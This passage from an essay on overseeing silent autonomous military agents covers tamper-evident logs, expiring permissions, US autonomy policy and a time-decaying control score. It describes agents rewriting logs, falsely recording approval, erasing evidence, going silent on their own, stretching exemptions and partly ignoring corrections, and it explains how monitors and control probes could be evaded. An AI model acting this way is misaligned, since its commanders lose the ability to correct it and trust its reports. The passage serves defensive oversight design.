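An agent with full control of the computer could also rewrite the entire chain and recalculate every hash. As *aiAuthZ* (2026) explains, auditors can detect this only if someone elsewhere holds an earlier hash for comparison. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a 32-byte fingerprint to represent a whole batch of entries. At the rate in the worked example, the boat could covertly send those 32 bytes in about six seconds. Once the control room had the fingerprint, the agent could no longer change any entry in that batch without being caught. A few such transmissions would make a long silent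 record much more trustworthy.

None of this proves that the agent wrote everything down. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their recorder doesn't guarantee completeness, or the reliability of entries written after an attacker takes over the computer. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that auditors need a second record that the agent does not write. On the boat, this could come from a sealed device wired to the rudder, engine, radio and satellite-navigation receiver. If that device records the transmitter switching on at 03:10 and the agent's log has no matching entry, the auditor has found an omission.

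Permission also needs evidence separate from the agent's own log. Zhao describes a hypothetical agent that logs a user's confirmation, supposedly given in the chat window, and then emails a document outside the firm. The firm's authorisation server holds no matching approval, so the log entry does not prove that the agent had permission. The same test would expose an agent that falsely recorded its manager's approval, as Gemini did in one simulation. When a boat is permitted to go silent, the commander's own system should hold a record of that permission, with its times and area. If a fault causes the record to be missing, Zhao would have the auditor call the question undecidable instead of assuming that the agent obeyed.

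An enemy who captures the boat could read its record. To guard against this, the boat can encrypt each entry with a public key while the private key stays ashore, so even the boat can't read the entry afterward. But the agent needs some of its memory and current orders in readable form to work, and a skilled enemy might recover those. The boat could also erase the encrypted contents when somebody opens the hull. *aiAuthZ* shows how to clear the contents of old entries while preserving proof that each decision took place, but auditors then lose most of the explanation for those decisions. A physical switch should trigger the erasure rather than the agent, because the agent could use it to destroy evidence of its own misconduct and blame the enemy.

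Even a perfect log can't help overseers prevent harm during a mission if they receive it only when the boat returns. If the boat rams a fishing vessel on the third day and comes home on the tenth, the log may show who was responsible and help engineers fix the fault, but it comes too late to protect the crew.

### Limits and permissions that work without a link

Limits set before departure can prevent some harm while the boat is silent. They work best, as does a two-hour limit on silence, when a simple device enforces them.

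| Limit | How to enforce it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Area | A separate navigation controller turns the boat back at the boundary | The enemy sends false satellite-navigation signals, or the map is wrong |
| Time | A timer ends the silence or the mission | The time runs out at a dangerous moment |
| Targets | A weapon controller accepts only targets on a list | The agent wrongly identifies a vessel as one on the list |
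| Irreversible actions | A lock opens only with a fresh code from the commander | A real emergency arises and no code can arrive |

A code should authorize one specific action. Zhao makes this point about ordinary software, where an approval to send an email should specify the recipient and the attachment. Permission to sink a vessel should likewise specify the vessel, the place and the period, so that the agent can't use an old code on a new target. These limits preserve the commander's control over the worst outcomes, but they make the boat less useful when something unexpected happens.

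Permission can also expire unless the commander renews it. The shore station might broadcast a renewal every six hours, with each one valid for 24 hours. The boat only has to listen. If the commander loses confidence in the agent, he or she can stop the renewals, and the agent's authority will end within a day even if it never receives a direct order to stop. The agent must not control the timer.

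With these settings, the boat has to miss four renewals in a row before its permission lapses. If bad reception blocks one broadcast in ten at random, this would happen in about one in 300 ten-day missions. But an enemy could deliberately end the mission by jamming the broadcast for a day. A longer expiry time makes this harder, but gives a faulty agent longer to do damage. Renewal also becomes a formality if the commander has heard nothing from the boat and renews out of habit.

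The most serious danger is that a boat may abandon its task when stopping is unsafe. If it turned for home as a patrol craft passed, the movement might expose it. Similarly, a software agent that stopped halfway through changing a power station's controls could leave them in a worse state than if it had finished or never begun.

Permission should therefore lapse in stages. At the deadline, the agent would lose permission to start anything irreversible. It would then make its current task safe and leave by a route that planners had already chosen. The commander should also decide beforehand which tasks may continue past the deadline and for how long, because an agent that could always claim it was a bad time to stop would have no real deadline.

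### The case for meaningful human command

Some writers think limits like these could provide most of the human authority that military AI needs. *Meaningful human command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes "advance control directives", in which commanders set out what an autonomous system may do in a range of situations. These are modeled on advance care directives, in which patients record their wishes in case they later can't speak for themselves.

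Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, base their version of oversight on mission command. The machine is the subordinate, and the commander sets the risks it may accept. They contrast this with "meaningful human control", which they say requires informed operators, a way to intervene in time, a well-tested system and clear accountability. They object mainly to the constant supervision that such control needs. A continuous link gives the enemy something to jam or attack, and waiting for a person wastes the machine's speed. Commanders are already responsible for subordinates they can't watch every minute.

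This argument is strong for a boat that has to hide. Critics reply that limits set beforehand can't replace the ability to intervene, because commanders can't foresee everything. Hepworth and colleagues show the difficulty with a fictional example. A commander orders an uncrewed vehicle to take a wounded soldier to hospital, and to send a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle can't get its message through and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves when the message finally arrives.

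Hepworth and colleagues present this as good initiative, and in this case it probably was, since waiting by the tree might have killed the soldier. But the vehicle relaxed its limit because it had lost contact, which is when a commander most needs the limit to hold. It was also already partway through the detour when the approval came. A better order would have specified what to do if no reply came, perhaps capping any detour at 10%.

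More careful orders would solve that problem but not every problem like it. Suppose a relief ship anchors inside the boat's permitted area on the fourth day, and the agent mistakes it for a warship on the target list. The boat would be within every limit its commander set. If officers ashore know about the relief ship, they can still warn a listen-only boat. If only the boat has seen the ship, they can prevent the attack only if the boat reports to them first or if they have kept its weapon locked.

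Hepworth and colleagues list communication in both directions among the main requirements for meaningful human command, so their proposal depends on some contact with the machine. A commander who allows a long silence should therefore specify a few events that the boat must report even at the risk of detection, such as an alarm from its onboard monitor. The report could be a single status line, and the separate monitor should be able to send it, because an agent that is confidently wrong won't detect the error it should report.

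## Rules for agents out of contact, and how to interpret their silence

A careful commander can decide before departure what a boat may do while it is silent. Policy determines whether the commander must do so. The first version of Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, had a rule for lost contact, but the 2023 version does not.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The old rule, in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), applied to semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. Engineers had to design such weapons on uncrewed platforms so that "in the event of degraded or lost communications" they would not select and attack new targets by themselves. A drone that lost its link could still attack a target its operator had already chosen.

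The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced that text and omits the clause. The new version mentions degraded communications only in its glossary, which lists "communications degradation" and "jamming" among the possible causes of a weapon's failure.

The deletion probably changed less than it seems to. Under the 2012 rules, a weapon that would pick its own targets after losing contact did not count as semi-autonomous, so it generally needed special approval from three senior officials. Under the 2023 rules, a weapon with any autonomous mode generally needs the same kind of approval, and a fallback mode for lost contact would count. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, does not include the deletion among the changes he considers most significant in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. Still, engineers no longer have a plain instruction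 about what a weapon must not do when its link fails.

Another rule became stricter in 2023. Both versions require a weapon that can't complete an attack within its commander's intended limits to either stop or turn to a person. The 2012 version required it to "seek" more operator input before continuing, while the 2023 version requires it to "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". An agent that has asked a question and heard nothing back has sought input but hasn't obtained any. If the department chose "obtain" deliberately, an armed boat that reaches its limits while keeping radio silence has to break off the attack unless it transmits and waits for an answer.

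Those limits now cover geography as well as time, and Scharre concludes that the department can't field autonomous weapons unbounded in either. He also points out that an operator is by definition a person. Agents that approved each other's plans, as some did before the attack on Hugging Face, would not satisfy the rule.

It is less clear whether a silence the agent chose would have counted as "degraded or lost" communications, but reading the phrase to include it makes much more sense. The clause existed because nobody could approve a new target while the link was down, and that is equally true when the agent is the cause. Still, the wording suggests something that happens to a link, such as jamming or a broken antenna, rather than an agent switching off a working radio. A new clause could settle the matter by applying whenever operators are out of contact with the weapon, for any reason.

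The 2023 definition of failure is easier to apply to an agent's own choice to stop reporting. It includes any inability of a system to perform as intended, so a boat that stops sending the reports its commander ordered has arguably failed, whatever its reasons. But the department wants to minimise failures to prevent unintended attacks, so a boat that goes silent and attacks nobody is of little concern under this policy.

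### Most AI agents fall outside it

The directive does not cover cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms or anything that is not a weapon system. Most of the military agents the Pentagon has announced belong to at least one of these groups.

| System | Does the 2023 directive cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The harbour-watching boat, unarmed | No | It is an unarmed platform |
| The same boat with a weapon that fires only at targets an operator has selected | Yes | The weapon is semi-autonomous |
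| The same boat with a weapon that selects its own targets | Yes, usually with senior approval before development and again before fielding | The weapon is autonomous |
| ECHOTRIBBLE, the Army's planned hacking agent | Almost certainly not | It is a cyberspace capability |
| Agent Network, which offers commanders options | Probably not | It gives advice and is not itself a weapon |

The best-known US policy on autonomous weapons does not cover ECHOTRIBBLE, though other rules on cyber operations may. This is the policy's most worrying omission, because the weapon would rarely report. The policy's boundaries are also open to argument, as Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

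Even where the directive applies, silence can undermine one of its exceptions. An uncrewed boat may carry a defensive weapon that selects its own targets, without senior approval, if the weapon attacks only equipment and an operator supervises it. Supervision means that the operator can step in and end an attack before it does unacceptable damage. An operator who has heard nothing from the boat for an hour doesn't know that an attack has begun. But the definition concerns how engineers designed the weapon, so the weapon might remain exempt even while nobody was supervising it. A navy could lock the weapon whenever the boat stops reporting, but the boat would then be defenceless against the patrol it was hiding from.

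The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI still apply to agents outside the directive. One requires the department to be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". An agent that turned off its receiver would make that impossible. But the principle is too general to set a limit on how long a boat may stay silent.

The directive is also due to change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security, which the law firm Crowell & Moring thought could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews. The deadline was 3 September, so a newer text may already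 have replaced the 2023 one. The White House wants the update to ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command". That would be a good basis for a rule against self-imposed silence.

### The 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the procedures US forces use to decide what to fire at, without announcing the change. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not published it. Bloomberg News reviewed a copy and described it in June, in a report that NDTV carried.

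The doctrine calls current practice "human in the loop", meaning a person initiates each action. A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems.

This change would make a loss of contact much more dangerous. If a person has to start every action, a broken link prevents the action because the order never arrives. But if the AI system starts the action and a person only monitors it, the action goes ahead unmonitored when the link breaks. Engineers can make the system stop when nobody is monitoring it, but somebody has to require that.

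A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department keeps a human in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is consistent with the doctrine, because the official was describing today's systems and the chapter is about future ones. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and says that AI-assisted decisions require clear ethical guidelines, but it doesn't supply them. The public has seen only the passages that Bloomberg quoted, so whether the doctrine covers lost contact is unknown.

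### Judgement beforehand or control throughout

Critics of US policy dispute its wording on human oversight of weapons, which matters a great deal for silent agents. Since 2012, the Pentagon has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group, wants a treaty that requires "meaningful human control" instead, and calls the Pentagon's 2023 directive an "inadequate response" to the dangers of autonomous weapons.

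Human Rights Watch objects that the department removed several references to control, including one to the loss of control of a weapon to unauthorised parties. A defence official told campaigners that the department made the change for technical accuracy, and because people kept asking how control differed from judgement. Human Rights Watch thinks "control" is the better word because it includes the mental judgement and the physical act needed to prevent harm.

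Radio silence affects these two standards differently. A commander can exercise judgement before the boat sails, but physically stopping it requires a link that works at the time. A silent agent could therefore meet the American standard quite easily. Even a boat that receives messages but doesn't send them would meet the stricter standard only in part, since officers could stop an attack but might not know about it.

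For weapons that choose their own targets, Human Rights Watch has the stronger case, because no commander can foresee every ship that will enter an area. The Pentagon's standard is easier to defend for a weapon that can attack only one target its operator has already identified. Neither position helps much with an agent that only watches a harbour, because the Pentagon's standard and the treaty proposals are both about weapons.

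It is also hard to know how strictly officials apply the American standard. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson's 2019 statement that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. When campaigners asked again in 2023, an official would not discuss individual weapons. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

### A control score that falls with time

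Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes rules specifically for military AI agents. The worked example uses surveillance drones, so the rules would cover the unarmed boat that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. The framework measures how much control people have at each moment, rather than whether a person is in the loop.

The result is a Control Quality Score between 0 and 1, which combines six measurements:

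- how closely the agent's understanding of its orders matches what the operator meant
- how much the agent changes its behaviour when someone corrects it
- how far its beliefs about the situation agree with the operator's
- how much remains of its budget for actions that nobody can undo
- how recently it synchronised with its overseers, by sending a summary of its state
- what share of the agents in its group respond and behave consistently.

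The score is the lowest of the six measurements. An agent with a perfect 1 on five of them and 0.3 on the other scores 0.3. An average would give it 0.88, which would look good even if the 0.3 meant that the agent was ignoring most corrections.

The measurement for synchronisation is:

n₅ = 1 − (time since last synchronisation ÷ maximum time allowed)

It stops at 0 once the maximum has passed. Suppose the maximum is 60 minutes. (The figures in Sahoo's example imply something between 30 and 65 minutes, if the drones last synchronised at their scheduled checkpoints.) Even if everything else is perfect, silence alone then has these effects:

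| Time since last synchronisation | Highest possible score | Level | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 12 minutes | Above 0.8 | Normal | Continue the mission |
| 12 to 24 minutes | 0.8 to 0.6 | Elevated | Continue, with more frequent checks |
| 24 to 36 minutes | 0.6 to 0.4 | Restricted | Take only reversible actions, and synchronise |
| 36 to 48 minutes | 0.4 to 0.2 | Minimal | Protect itself; anything else needs explicit permission |
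| Over 48 minutes | Below 0.2 | Safe state | Follow a predefined safe behaviour |

After 30 minutes the score is at most 0.5, so the agent may take only reversible actions. After 48 minutes it must enter the safe state. A separate rule limits the agent to reversible actions after one missed or unconfirmed checkpoint, until it synchronises again. For a boat that reports every ten minutes, this restriction starts sooner, at the first missed report.

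In Sahoo's example, eight drones watch a river crossing. After 23 minutes an enemy feeds three of them false sensor data about an important target, and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander tells the drones to ignore the target. Two of the three obey fully, but the third moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere, and the score drops to 0.58. All eight drones are then restricted to reversible actions. The commander resets some of the third drone's beliefs, and by minute 45 the score has risen to 0.86.

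The scenario and its numbers are invented, so they show how the framework should work but not whether it would. The scenario also depends on constant contact. The commander found the disobedient drone by comparing its beliefs and behaviour with the orders, which would have been impossible if the drones had been silent. On a silent boat, a separate device could still keep time and count irreversible actions, but most of the other measurements need information from both ends of the link.

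Concealment also conflicts with the framework's rule that an agent at the restricted level must synchronise, because a hiding boat would have to transmit to do so. At the minimal level, an agent may act only to protect itself, and one that feared detection could count staying silent as self-protection. Planned silence by some boats could also restrict the others. If 13 boats in a fleet of 30 stopped responding, only 17 would count as responsive, and the group measurement would fall to 0.57. All 30 would then lose permission for irreversible actions, including the 17 still reporting normally.

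The score is still worth keeping, because when contact fails by accident, it makes sense to narrow an agent's freedom as its overseers' information goes out of date. Sahoo also wants the restrictions enforced by a part of the system that the agent can't influence, so that it can't argue its way past them. But the formula counts only elapsed time, whatever the reason for the silence, so a commander who wants a boat to hide for two hours needs an exemption.

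### An exemption the agent can't stretch

The simplest exemption is a longer maximum. To keep the boat's score above 0.6 for two hours, the commander would have to raise the maximum from 60 minutes to 300. But the new maximum would apply to every silence on the mission, so an agent that stopped reporting without permission could carry on for two hours before its score triggered restrictions, and for four hours before it had to enter the safe state.

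Pausing the clock during approved periods is more precise. If the approved period runs from 02:00 to 04:00, an ordinary timer can enforce it. An approval that applies "when a patrol comes within five kilometres" is more useful at sea but much easier to abuse, because the agent decides from its own radar when the exemption starts.

A separate device could check the radar contact, although a fake patrol might fool both the device and the agent. The commander could also cap the total time an agent stays silent. Sahoo gives each agent a budget for irreversible actions, and a navy could similarly allow perhaps six hours of silence over a ten-day mission, with no more than two hours at a time. An agent that used its six hours hiding from fishing boats would have none left when a patrol came. The navy might lose a boat as a result, but the cap would limit the harm from a bad agent without anyone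 having to prove it was bad. The exemption should pause only the synchronisation clock and leave the limit on irreversible actions in force.

Sahoo's "control probes" could help during the silence. These are small, harmless corrections that look like routine orders, so an agent can't tell when its overseers are testing it. A boat in listen-only operation can receive them and doesn't need to transmit a reply. Officers might order it to move two kilometres along the coast, then check a satellite picture to see whether it did. Without a satellite overhead, the onboard record could show later whether the boat had obeyed. Failure to move would still be ambiguous, because a jammed receiver or a broken engine would produce the same picture.

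### What silence tells the control room

When a boat stops reporting, the officers ashore can't tell from the silence alone whether an enemy has jammed it, a wave has broken its antenna, a commander has ordered it to hide, or its AI agent has decided to stop. They need to estimate how likely the last explanation is, which depends heavily on how common the others are.

Suppose a navy runs 10,000 missions. On 10% of them, contact is lost for an innocent reason, and on 0.1% the agent imposes the silence itself. That makes 1,000 innocent silences and ten self-imposed ones. The chance that any particular silence is self-imposed is:

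10 ÷ (1,000 + 10) ≈ 1%

An officer who accused the agent every time it went silent would be wrong 99 times in 100. After a few months, officers would probably stop taking silence seriously, even though ten of those boats had stopped reporting without permission.

Further information changes the odds. Suppose the 1,000 innocent silences consist of 600 that a commander authorised, 300 from jamming or bad reception and 100 from damage. If commanders tell the control room about authorised silences in advance, officers can set those 600 aside. An expected return time helps a little more. Suppose that six hours after the first missed report, 270 of the 300 boats with radio trouble are back in contact, while all 100 damaged boats and eight of the ten whose agents chose to stop reporting are still silent.

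| What the control room knows | Innocent silences | Self-imposed silences | Chance that it is self-imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A boat has stopped reporting | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| No commander authorised it | 400 | 10 | 2.4% |
| The boat is still silent after six hours | 130 | 8 | 5.8% |
| The boat has come home, and a sealed recorder shows that the agent switched off a working transmitter | 1 | 7 | 88% |

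For the last row, suppose that 78 of the overdue boats eventually return, including all eight whose agents chose silence. The recorders incriminate seven of those eight agents and, because of a fault, wrongly incriminate one of the other 70. That leaves 70 boats whose recorders support an innocent explanation, and only one of their agents chose silence. The chance of self-imposed silence for a boat in this group is therefore 1 in 70, or 1.4%, so the record can also clear an agent.

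All these rates are invented, and nobody has published real ones for military agents, but the pattern would hold for many plausible values. While the boat is away, officers can raise their estimate of the probability to only a few per cent. They get the evidence that settles the question when the boat returns, and if it never returns, they have no record.

More reliable radios would also make silence more informative, even if the agents behaved exactly as before. If innocent losses of contact fell from 10% of missions to 1%, there would be 100 of them for every ten self-imposed silences, and about 9% of unexplained silences would be the agent's choice.

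Officers can look to other boats for clues about why one has gone silent. If several boats in one area go quiet along with a nearby crewed ship, the likely cause is jamming. If boats on different coasts stop reporting on the same night and all run the same model, officers should suspect the model.

If the agent's last message says the boat is going silent because of a patrol, officers can nearly rule out damage and jamming as the original cause. If no commander approved the silence, they also know that the agent imposed it. They still need other evidence that the patrol exists.

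Officers shouldn't wait just because the probability is low. Of the 138 boats still silent after six hours, 100 are damaged, and a damaged boat may drift into neutral waters or enemy hands. The first response should be useful whatever the cause of the silence. Officers can check the boat's expected position with another sensor, warn friendly ships nearby, broadcast fresh orders and stop renewing the boat's permission to act. These steps do little harm if the agent is innocent. Ordering the boat to transmit is riskier, and officers should normally do it only with good reason to think that no enemy is listening or that the boat is about to do something worse than reveal itself.

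Much of this depends on arrangements made before the boat left, including the kind of alarm for overdue vessels that Leyte lacked in 1945. Before approving a silence, and again when one begins unexpectedly, officers can check six things:

| Check | Good answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it? | A named commander, in a record the agent can't edit | Only the agent's own log or message mentions permission |
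| Which emitters are off? | Those that the order lists | The agent has also shut down equipment that gives off no signal |
| How long will it last? | Until a fixed time, with an alarm ashore if the boat is late | "Until the danger has passed" |
| Can orders still get in? | Yes, and engineers have tested the receiver in this mode | The receiver is off, or nobody knows |
| Is the boat keeping a record? | Yes, with a second record that the agent doesn't write | The log has a gap that matches the silence |
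| Who will review it? | A named auditor outside the unit, by a set date | Nobody, because the mission succeeded |

The boat off the hostile harbour does badly on this list. No commander authorised its silence, and its promise to resume reporting when the patrol has gone sets no time limit. The officers don't know whether its receiver is on or whether it is keeping a log, and nobody has arranged a review.
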